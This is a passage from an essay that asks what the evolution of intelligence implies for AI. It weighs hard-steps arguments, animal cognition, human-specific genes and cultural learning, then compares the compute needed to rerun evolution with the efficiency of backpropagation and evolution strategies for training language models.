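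### How much luck the dates imply

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses the dates of the transitions to estimate how long each would typically take. It gives equal starting probability to every tenfold range of waiting times, from a few minutes to 10^19 years, and then corrects for the fact that observers see only histories in which the transitions happened.

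In a version with three transitions (life, complex cells and intelligence), the starting assumptions gave a 27 percent probability that Earth had more than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence in its habitable lifetime. Taking the dates of the transitions into account lowered that probability to 0.2 percent. It also raised the probability that the chance was below one in a trillion from 49 to 94 percent.

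The dates rule out very short waits, because an easy transition would not have taken a billion years. They can't rule out very long waits, because any that ended too late would have left no observers. The probability removed from short waits therefore moves to longer ones, and the starting assumptions determine how it is divided between waits of ten billion years and waits a billion times longer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how much the range of assumed waits would have to shrink to reverse the result. In a similar three-transition model, capping each typical wait at about 6 billion years would give even odds that Earth had more than a 10 percent chance of success. They consider that cap too restrictive, and it probably is, but nobody has measured the upper end of the range. The analysis shows more convincingly that extreme luck fits the dates than that it occurred.

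Small red dwarfs can last about a trillion years, which would give hard steps far more time to occur. If planets around red dwarfs were as habitable as Earth, almost all observers would live on them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore use the model to predict that red dwarf systems are more than 10,000 times less suitable for complex life.

Even if the path to human intelligence was improbable, other paths to intelligence might not be. A letter in the journal Inference reports a similar objection from the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver, who sees no good reason to assume that the major transitions on Earth also happen elsewhere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if much easier paths existed, we should expect our own ancestors to have taken one. Their reply is reasonable for biological paths, but engineers can take paths that no organism could, such as copying a trained brain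 or adjusting billions of connections by calculation.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter could not think of a reason why intelligence would arrive long after it became easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues propose that Earth's environment did not allow it sooner. Today, people can live permanently only where the air contains at least 53 to 59 percent of the oxygen found at sea level. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 percent of its history. Complex cells and animals also need oxygen, though much less, and the atmosphere contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Each step toward human intelligence may have followed fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

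Their alternative also has to explain why each candidate step seems to have happened only once. Biologists often treat this as a sign that a step is improbable, but Mills and colleagues suggest other explanations:

- Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium over a billion years ago. A type of amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar 90 to 140 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, scientists would probably never have learned of it.
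- The first lineage to take a step may have filled the available niche and left later ones no room.
- A successful lineage may have destroyed the conditions that made its own origin possible. Life probably began without oxygen, and then filled the atmosphere with it.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative assumes that the environmental changes were themselves likely, but the rise of oxygen could have been a lucky geological event. They suggest testing this by looking at the atmospheres of other planets. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on planets like Earth, several of the proposed steps cannot be hard.

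Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that each step might have waited for the right conditions, but thinks this leaves too much to coincidence. The gaps between the steps are similar to one another and to the time Earth has left, and we would have no reason to expect that from a series of unrelated delays. Hanson also argues that something must be very improbable, because otherwise expanding civilizations would be visible in the sky. The similar gaps seem weaker evidence than he suggests, for the reasons above. The match with the time remaining is harder to dismiss, but it is a single coincidence, and one hard step could explain it.

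Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version in which two late transitions could not begin until oxygen levels were high enough. This made fast transition rates more probable, since those two transitions had evidently happened soon after becoming possible. But more than 60 percent of the probability remained on rates that gave intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. The oxygen record removes much of the reason to believe in hard steps, but it doesn't rule them out.

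Catastrophes may also have delayed intelligence by undoing earlier steps. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add such setbacks to Carter's model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. In this model, planets where intelligence evolves tend to be those where the steps happened in quick succession, before a catastrophe could reverse them. The usual calculation would then underestimate the number of hard steps, and the limit on recent ones would be less certain. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the same problem but expect a modest effect at plausible rates of catastrophe.

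### Crows, parrots and octopuses

Other intelligent animals, such as crows and octopuses, provide a different kind of evidence, because people could have existed without them and so the selection effect doesn't guarantee that they exist. When distant lineages evolve the same ability separately (convergent evolution), the ability probably isn't extremely hard to evolve from their common ancestor.

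The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools. The crow and human lineages split about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools for catching insects and deceive other crows that might steal their food. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to have some sense of number.

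The group AI Impacts has compared parrots with monkeys more directly. It asked more than 80 non-experts to read descriptions of behaviors from two bird and two primate species and rate how much thought each behavior seemed to require. They rated neither group as smarter overall, but they rated the macaw above the smaller-brained grey parrot, and the squirrel monkey above the smaller-brained owl monkey. The study covered only four species, and a description can miss an animal's best abilities. Still, the result does not support the idea that primates have a uniquely effective type of brain.

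Studies published in *Science* in 2025 tested whether similar behavior in birds and mammals could come from circuits that both inherited. They examined the pallium, the upper part of the brain that includes the cortex in mammals. *Birds Separately Evolved Complex Brains* (Novella, 2025) describes how researchers compared when and where neurons in the pallium form in the embryos of birds, reptiles and mammals. Neurons in comparable circuits formed at different times and places. The researchers also compared hundreds of genes, cell by cell. Birds had kept most of the inhibitory neurons (which dampen activity) found in other vertebrates, but most of their excitatory neurons (which pass signals on) had evolved in a new way. A few types, including some in the hippocampus, resembled those of mammals and are probably very old.

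This is better evidence than behavior alone, because it suggests that the circuits of a capable brain evolved in at least two ways. The particular cell types and development of the mammalian cortex are therefore unlikely to be essential to complex learning or tool use. The studies don't show whether neurons in general, or the older cell types that birds and mammals share, are essential.

### What the common ancestor may have had already

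A trait that evolved many times may still have been hard to evolve from scratch, because the lineages may have inherited key parts of it from a common ancestor. Image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, and the last common ancestor of all animals with eyes already had both. Similarly, the wormlike ancestor of octopuses and humans may have had neurons that happened to be unusually well suited to building larger brains. If so, its descendants would have inherited that advantage, and it would be no surprise that several clever animals evolved later, even if evolving such neurons in the first place took enormous luck.

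Shulman therefore sees three possible explanations for the intelligence of other animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. There may be a hard step between people and animals like crows. Or the common ancestor may have had a rare brain design that was easy to extend.

The dates provide little evidence for or against the rare-design explanation. Suppose that most planets quickly evolve some kind of nervous system, but usually one that cannot evolve into anything very intelligent. Animals with this poorer design then fill every niche and prevent a better one from evolving. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such dead ends would reduce the number of planets with intelligent life without changing how long it typically takes to evolve on the planets where it does. People would see no delay in their own history, because their ancestors had the better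 design from the start.

A later hard step remains possible because no other lineage has developed advanced technology. The biologist Ernst Mayr pointed out that only one of about 50 billion species on Earth had evolved human-like intelligence. Humans may be part of the reason, because they have taken over the niche of dominant tool user and may have contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals. But competition from humans cannot explain why no animal developed technology in the millions of years before them.

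The failure of other clever animals to develop technology is only weak evidence that human intelligence was a matter of luck. Suppose that ten lineages of clever animals have each existed for 20 million years without developing technology. These invented figures add up to 200 million years, so the average wait for one lineage is unlikely to be shorter than about 67 million years. But if it were 67 million years, ten lineages would still produce a technological species about once every 7 million years. The absence of other technological species is therefore compatible both with intelligence being almost certain to evolve eventually and with it almost never evolving.

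### The possibilities that remain

The self-indication assumption rules out extreme luck in the evolution of human intelligence almost from the start, whereas under the self-sampling assumption the evidence rules out only some forms of it.

| Possibility | Evidence from evolution | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The path to humans included hundreds of hard steps | Strongly against, because Earth has too much time left | Evolution would be a poor guide to what any search can find |
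| Complex learning and tool use are extremely hard to evolve even from a good nervous system | Strongly against, because several lineages evolved them | A search might fail well below human level |
| Life or complex cells took extreme luck | Open | Very little, since engineers can skip both steps |
| The first neurons or brain designs took extreme luck | Open | Artificial networks might lack whatever made those designs extensible |
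| One step between clever animals and humans took extreme luck | Open | A search might reach animal-level abilities and then stall |
| There were no hard steps, only delays | Open | Evolution would be good evidence that a simple search can be enough |

The argument from evolution is therefore most likely to fail at early nervous systems or at whatever separates humans from other clever animals. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose symbolic language as the later step. They argue that language and the genetic code were the two hardest transitions, because each needed a code and something that could interpret it to emerge together. Genes specify the molecules that read genes, for example, so neither is much use without the other. They use game theory to argue that evolution could follow only a narrow path to such a system, and that small disturbances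 would push it off course.

This argument is a conjecture and does not estimate the odds. If it is right about language, the hard step it identifies would matter less for a language model than for an ape. Pretraining uses text from people who already have a language, so the model has to learn an existing language rather than help invent one.

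## What changed between apes and humans

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago, so any hard step between clever animals and people must have occurred since then. The human brain may simply be a larger ape brain, it may contain a new mechanism, or people may have gained a way to accumulate knowledge across generations. More than one of these explanations could be right. Which ones are right matters for machine learning because engineers can easily make a network larger and can train it on knowledge people have already gathered, but they may not know how to supply a missing mechanism.

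### A larger primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that brain size increases with neuron number at different rates in different groups of animals. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, whereas the same increase makes a primate brain only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent brain the size of a human one would have about 12 billion neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, close to what the primate rule predicts, and the same rule gives chimpanzees about 28 billion. She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that its number of neurons might explain its abilities.

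The estimate of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men, which only justify an estimate of 73 to 99 billion for the average. Another team used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. The women's brains were lighter, and if the number of neurons is proportional to brain weight, scaling down the men's average to match gives about 74 billion. The lowest plausible average, 61 billion, is still more than twice the estimate for chimpanzees.

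Having many neurons is not enough by itself for human-level intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, but 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The human cerebral cortex alone has roughly 17 billion, about a fifth of all the neurons in the human brain.

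In Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman used Herculano-Houzel's work to support scaling, the strategy of making networks larger and training them for longer. Human brains are more than three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and humans have a longer childhood in which to learn. Shulman compared these differences to scaling, which has repeatedly given AI systems abilities that skeptics expected them to lack.

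A childhood as long as a human's would have been too risky for other animals. If half of a species' young die every three months, half survive a childhood of three months, but only about one in 1,000 survives a childhood of 30 months. By contrast, training a neural network ten times as long costs only about ten times as much. Shulman thinks human ancestors escaped the usual limits because they were large and long-lived, and because language and technology gave them more to learn.

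The increase is small, which is a problem for this account if scale has to explain everything. Humans have three times as many neurons as apes and perhaps twice as long a childhood, which together make a factor of about six. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. If a factor of six separates apes from people, either the ape brain was already close to a threshold or something else multiplied the effect.

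We can also infer little from neuron counts about how a brain connects its neurons. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements in which the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and about 9 percent in marmosets. Selection may have favored this region in humans, but its share also rises with brain size across the three species, so the difference may be another effect of scale.

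### Genes that only humans have

Geneticists can look for new brain mechanisms by studying genes that other living primates lack. The best-studied example is ARHGAP11B, which arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. *Evolutionary key for a bigger brain*, a 2020 announcement from the Max Planck institute MPI-CBG in Dresden, describes how a single letter of the gene later changed from C to G, probably between 1.5 million and 500,000 years ago. That change gave the protein a new sequence of 47 amino acids, which it needs to increase the number of brain stem cells.

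*Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* (Fischer, Fernández Ortuño et al., 2022) tested the gene in organoids, clumps of tissue a few millimeters across that resemble a developing brain. The researchers inserted ARHGAP11B into some of the cells in organoids grown from chimpanzee stem cells. Two days later, the share of basal progenitors, a type of dividing cell that produces neurons, was twice as high among those cells and their descendants as in organoids without the gene. When the researchers blocked the gene's function in human organoids, the number of basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level.

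The gene has similar effects in living animals. Marmoset fetuses that carried it developed a larger, folded neocortex. The researchers stopped the experiment about 50 days before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how it would have affected the animals' behavior. Xing and colleagues (2021) gave the gene to mice, whose neocortex stayed larger into adulthood and who showed more flexible memory.

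NOTCH2NL, a family of human-specific genes, also seems to increase the number of neurons. According to *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2025), these genes cause stem cells to renew themselves more often before turning into neurons. The larger pool of stem cells can then produce more neurons. Both examples suggest an increase in neurons rather than new circuits.

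A third gene, SRGAP2C, has more effect on connections and on the pace of development. In mice it increases the number of connections that some neurons receive. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, put it into macaques and repeatedly scanned four of them and four ordinary macaques. The altered monkeys' brains started out smaller and kept growing for longer. Their synapses, the junctions between neurons, matured later, and the monkeys did better on tests of planning and carrying out movements. Four animals are too few to establish much about cognition, but slower development would fit Shulman's emphasis on a long childhood.

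Researchers found these genes by looking especially at those active in the stem cells of the growing cortex, so they were more likely to find ones that affect the number of neurons than other genes that changed. Changes in when and where older genes are active may have altered circuits in ways that are harder to detect. Still, ARHGAP11B shows that evolution could sometimes change the brain substantially without a complicated innovation. The nearest equivalent in a program that trains a network would be changing the number that sets the network's size.

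### Merge

The best-known proposal for a new mechanism is Merge, which Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky describe in *Why Only Us* (2016). Merge combines two items into a set, which can itself be merged with another item. Merging "the" and "apples" gives {the, apples}, and merging the result with "ate" gives {ate, {the, apples}}. Repeating this one operation can build phrases within phrases without limit. Berwick and Chomsky use the sentence "Instinctively, birds that fly swim" to show that people rely on this structure. English speakers connect "instinctively" with "swim", even though "fly" is closer.

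Berwick and Chomsky argue that Merge has no partial form, because a mind either can combine the results of earlier combinations or cannot. They suggest that a slight rewiring of the brain introduced it in one individual, probably within roughly the last 200,000 years. It would have improved that person's thinking before it helped anyone communicate. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has identified the rewiring or a gene responsible for it. Even a useful mutation usually disappears by chance when it starts in one individual. And even if Merge itself has no partial form, the ability to use it could have improved gradually, for example as memory for longer phrases increased.

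Merge is trivial for a computer. The programming language Lisp, designed in 1958, has an operation that joins two items into a pair and can join that pair to something else, but this did not make Lisp programs generally intelligent. If Merge made the difference between apes and people, it must have worked together with much that ape brains already had, such as concepts worth combining. Those foundations would be much harder to engineer than Merge.

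A standard language model has no built-in Merge operation, so it would have to learn something with the same effect. Text prediction at least rewards this, because a model that tracks nested phrases will make fewer errors. In "the birds that the cat chases swim", for example, the form of "swim" depends on "birds", not the nearer "cat".

### The same tests for toddlers and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better on every kind of test. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, checked this by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved and judging which of two quantities was larger. The social tasks included learning from a demonstration, using gestures,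 and working out what a person was trying to do. These are the percentages of correct responses:

| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' attention and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |
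| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Seventy-four percent of the chimpanzees succeeded at using a stick to reach a reward, compared with 23 percent of the children. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which later allow children to develop the rest of human cognition.

However, the social score depends heavily on one task, social learning, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Each participant had only three attempts at it, each time watching a person solve a simple but not obvious problem and then trying to solve it. The experimenters were human for all three species, which could have favored the children, although Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made no significant difference. They also consider another explanation for their results. Children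 did better than apes on three of the four causality tasks, so people may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and found that their results were largely comparable to those of apes. The tests may therefore miss differences that come with a larger brain. The children's brains were also still developing. By the time children far surpass chimpanzees at physical reasoning, they have had years of help from other people, so it is hard to separate the effects of brain development from those of culture.

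### Knowledge that outlives its discoverers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that human success depends mainly on knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. One example is how to prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains enough cyanide compounds to poison people slowly. Some Amazonian peoples make it safe by scraping, grating, washing and waiting over several days. Because the harm from a skipped step may take years to appear, a person would be unlikely to discover the whole process by trial and error, and is better off copying it faithfully. Henrich thinks such knowledge then changed human evolution by making good learners more likely to survive.

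Small differences in copying can greatly change how much knowledge accumulates. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The total levels off at 2 units if half survives each time, 10 if 90 percent survives, and 100 if 99 percent survives. More knowledge can also support a larger population, which makes more discoveries. Conversely, Shulman told Patel that the small, isolated population of Tasmania lost some fishing techniques. Shulman also said that other primates copy useful tricks but do not actively teach them, so they soon lose what they discover.

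If Henrich is right, natural selection produced a learner that could absorb what earlier people had found, and most of what makes an educated adult capable comes from that knowledge rather than from selection itself. A network trained on human text gets much of the same knowledge without having to rediscover it, so its abilities are weaker evidence of what a search could achieve from scratch.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, draws a further conclusion in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase during training, as human abilities did in a short stretch of evolution. Pope argues that the human jump had a specific cause:

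1. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it has learned disappears when it dies. Evolution keeps only slight changes in the genes.
2. If a brain makes two small changes per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years.
3. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they had learned, culture could advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

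The jump therefore came from no longer wasting what brains already learned, not from a sudden improvement in the brains themselves. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training, where companies put most of their computing power into one large model instead of splitting it among millions of tiny ones. If so, human history is no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. Pope allows that progress could become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

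The figure of 100,000 is only illustrative, because a change in one brain and a generation of selection are not comparable units, and members of a species mostly learn the same things. But the claim that culture changes faster than genes hardly depends on that figure. The claim about waste is easier to dispute. A language model can learn from its input during a conversation, but that learning is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves the result. If millions of copies could combine what they had learned, AI might also be able to draw on learning that now goes unused.

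### A few insights or a large stock of content

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about the gap between ape and human abilities in a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky reasoned that evolution had too little time, only a few million years, to add many complicated mechanisms to the ape brain. Yet humans, unlike chimpanzees, build spacecraft. He concluded that a few improvements to the brain's design must have had enormous effects, and that a few insights might do the same for AI.

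Hanson thought the important change was the ability to share knowledge. After that, human power grew through a vast number of small innovations, most of them useful only in particular situations. On this view, a capable mind needs a large stock of content more than a brilliant design, and no single AI project is likely to leap ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson therefore had some sympathy for Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models have since acquired far more content than Cyc by training on text. This supports Hanson's belief that content is important, but not his expectation that AI would have to gather it slowly.

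Six million years is about 240,000 human generations. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage is calculated to take about 614 generations to spread through a population of 10,000. If each mutation had to finish spreading before the next could start, at most about 390 could have spread in that time, even if each appeared without delay. Independent mutations can spread at the same time, so evolution could have made many more separate adjustments. The limit applies mainly to new mechanisms whose parts depend on one another.

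Yudkowsky's premise about time is therefore reasonable, but it fits Hanson's explanation as well as his own. A small improvement in copying could lead to a large stock of knowledge, just as one changed letter could lead to many more neurons. The premise also covers only the last six million years, about 1 percent of the time since humans and octopuses shared an ancestor. The ape brain evolved during the other 99 percent. A search might need few further changes to get from an ape's intelligence to a human's, but it would first have to reach an ape's.

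## How much computation evolution used and how much gradients save

Most of evolution's search took place in animals far simpler than apes, so Shulman and Bostrom mainly counted insects when they estimated the computation needed to rerun that search, as the argument from evolutionary algorithms requires. The total is far beyond what any computer can do. But an engineer could skip much of what evolution did, and gradient descent gets far more information from each trial than random mutation does.

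### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start counting evolution's computation with the first nervous systems, because engineers have electric power and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They count neurons rather than animals because an evolutionary program has to test candidate brains by letting them develop, learn and act, which usually takes much more computation than producing the variation.

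About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom raise this to 10^25 to include birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals. The figure is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Before agriculture, the entire human population had fewer than 10^18 neurons, less than a ten-millionth of the total.

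To replay a billion years in one year, a simulation must run 10^9 times faster than life. It therefore needs 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the computing speed required for one neuron in real time. That speed depends on how detailed the model of a neuron is:

| Model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year replay | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
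| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that rerunning evolution would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be about 10^34. To get 10^31, each neuron would have to require only a thousandth of an operation per second. The correction strengthens their conclusion that a straightforward rerun is infeasible.

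### Cotra's estimate and the largest training runs

In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate, known as the evolution anchor. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* explains that the estimate covers the computation of all animals from the first with neurons to modern humans. Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOPS to get 10^41 FLOP, and treated this as an upper bound on the computation general AI would need.

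A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so performing Cotra's total computation in one year would take about 3 × 10^33 FLOPS. That is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Cotra's 10^25 FLOPS is one operation per second for each neuron in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. The remaining factor of three is due to time, since Cotra's 10^16 seconds is about 320 million years rather than a billion.

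Both estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. In the forum discussion *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, a critic argues that including it could make the total much higher. One reply is that the search might consist of playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom also think an artificial environment that rewards reasoning could work better than a copy of nature. How much the estimates leave out depends on how realistic the surroundings need to be. Cotra's 10^25 FLOPS, divided among 10^19 insects, gives each a million operations per second. Using another million per second for each insect's surroundings would only double the total, and would be enough for a simple game but not for realistic air or water.

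The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest of known size, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers often don't publish these figures, and newer models have probably used more. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a forum post, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Cotra's total is about 80 trillion times that estimate.

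One of the largest data centers has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 floating-point operations per second. Running at full speed, it would need about 4.5 trillion years to perform 10^41 operations.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a single run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years. But much of the growth comes from spending more money, which can't keep multiplying for that long. If ordinary computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed, closing the gap would take 93 years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. Better algorithms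 are the more realistic way to close the gap because they reduce the searching needed.

### Effort that an engineer could avoid

Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom describe several kinds of waste:

- Selection improved many other traits, including immune systems, which have to keep evolving because parasites do.
- Intelligence often did not pay, because of the costs of large brains and long childhoods described earlier.
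- The same lethal mutations kept occurring, generation after generation.
- Selection made no use of similarities among mutations. A person who saw ten related changes fail would avoid the eleventh.
- Populations got stuck with designs that no small change could improve. An engineer could notice this and change the task, or provide a series of tests that get harder gradually.

Useful mutations were also slow to take hold. In an example from *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a mutation appears about once every hundred generations in a population of a million. Its 3 percent advantage gives it a 6 percent chance of spreading each time it appears, so it would have to appear about 17 times on average, which would take some 1,700 generations. It would then take about 920 more to reach everyone. Other species would still not have it, because they can't copy it the way an engineer can copy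 an improvement into every program at once.

Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Saving five orders would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, almost 800 million times the estimate for the largest runs of 2026. Saving ten would leave about 8,000 times that estimate, and saving 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about ten seconds.

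### What backpropagation adds

Someone who still used mutation and selection could also make those savings. Gradient descent adds another, because backpropagation finds the slope for every weight at once. It first runs the network forward to get the prediction and the error. It then works backward through the layers, calculating how much each intermediate result contributed to the error, and reuses each calculation for all the weights that feed into that result. In the simple earlier example with two weights, the factor 2 × (−5) appeared in both slopes, so it needed calculating only once.

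The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so finding the slope of the loss with respect to every weight takes about as much as three forward passes, however many weights the network has. Without backpropagation, one could estimate the slopes by changing each weight slightly and measuring the effect on the loss, but this would take about seven billion forward passes for a network with seven billion weights.

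One could instead change all the weights at random in a single trial. The result is still only one number, which indicates whether that particular combination of changes helped. In a large network, almost any random change is nearly at right angles to the direction of steepest improvement. Averaging many trials, weighted by their scores, cancels some of the irrelevant movement. With N trials and d weights, the average still contains about √((d − 1)/N) units of irrelevant movement for each unit of useful movement. These are the figures for 30 trials:

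| Weights | Evaluations to test each weight separately | Cost of backpropagation, in evaluations | Irrelevant movement per useful unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | About 3 | 0.2 |
| 60,000 | 60,001 | About 3 | 45 |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | About 3 | 15,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | About 3 | 180,000 |

Movement in irrelevant directions matters because the loss usually curves, so a step that is too long can carry the network across a valley and up the other side. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the best step along a random line achieves on average 1/d of the improvement from the best step along the gradient, where d is the number of weights. By this measure, backpropagation is about 20,000 times as efficient as random trials for a network with 60,000 weights, and about two billion times as efficient for one with seven billion.

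Natural selection also follows gradients, as in the law that Frank derived. Grimmer (2026) points out in *Direct From Darwin* that biologists have long described it this way, and concludes that it is a mistake to treat evolution as the standard example of a search without gradients. This is a fair point about the direction of evolution, but it doesn't mean that the search takes little computation. A population gets its gradients from the births and deaths of its members, whereas backpropagation calculates them from the structure of the network.

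### Thirty trials for billions of weights

Evolution strategies have worked for training large language models with very few altered copies, even though the two-billion-fold advantage suggests that random changes should be useless for this. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies per round for models with up to eight billion weights, whereas earlier studies had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million.

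They tested seven models on the arithmetic puzzle described earlier. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 and 21.4 for two standard reinforcement learning methods. It raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 percent, while reinforcement learning got it no higher than 0.5 percent. In most cases, the evolution strategy matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many training evaluations.

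The comparison was with reinforcement learning, not with backpropagation on text prediction, where the loss gives an exact slope for each piece of text. On the puzzle, a model receives a reward only after finishing its answer. Reinforcement learning uses backpropagation, but it has to estimate from a limited number of sampled answers which choices contributed to the reward, so its slopes are noisy too.

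Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, studied why so few trials are enough. They trained a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 rounds of 30 copies, or 15,000 trials, which is far too few to learn about each weight separately. For most of the run, all 30 copies did worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving.

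Suppose the original model scores 70 and three altered copies score 60, 62 and 64. Random changes to billions of weights are all almost exactly the same size, so they tend to do similar general damage. The differences between the scores still show which changes pointed in a better direction. The evolution strategy moves the model a little toward the third change and away from the first. The result can score above 70 because this combined step contains much less random movement than any single change.

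With 30 copies, there are about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for each useful one, as in the table. Dailey and colleagues calculate that the harm from this movement is proportional to the sum of the curvatures in all directions, divided by the number of copies. Directions in which the loss is flat add nothing to the sum, so a model with billions of weights may be easy to improve if only a few directions curve strongly. In the Sudoku experiment, the improvement per round stopped growing once the population reached about 30, which suggests the remaining noise was doing little harm.

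Pretraining is the most likely reason that so many directions are harmless. Qiu and colleagues suggest a link to earlier evidence that adapting a pretrained language model requires changes in relatively few independent directions. By contrast, when Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from random weights, a population of two did much worse than larger ones. Their largest population, of about a million, used around 180 times as many GPU-hours as training a comparison network with backpropagation. But when they applied the same method to a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, its accuracy on one set of competition mathematics problems rose from 13 to 30 percent after 12 hours on 32 chips.

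Researchers disagree about how reliable small populations are. *Hyper-ES* (2026) presents a proof that, with a limited population, most of each update misses the useful direction, and concludes that evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable when they act directly on all the weights of a large language model. It proposes searching a much smaller space built from directions already known to reduce the loss. Dailey and colleagues agree that most of the movement is irrelevant, but their measurements suggest that a pretrained model can tolerate it.

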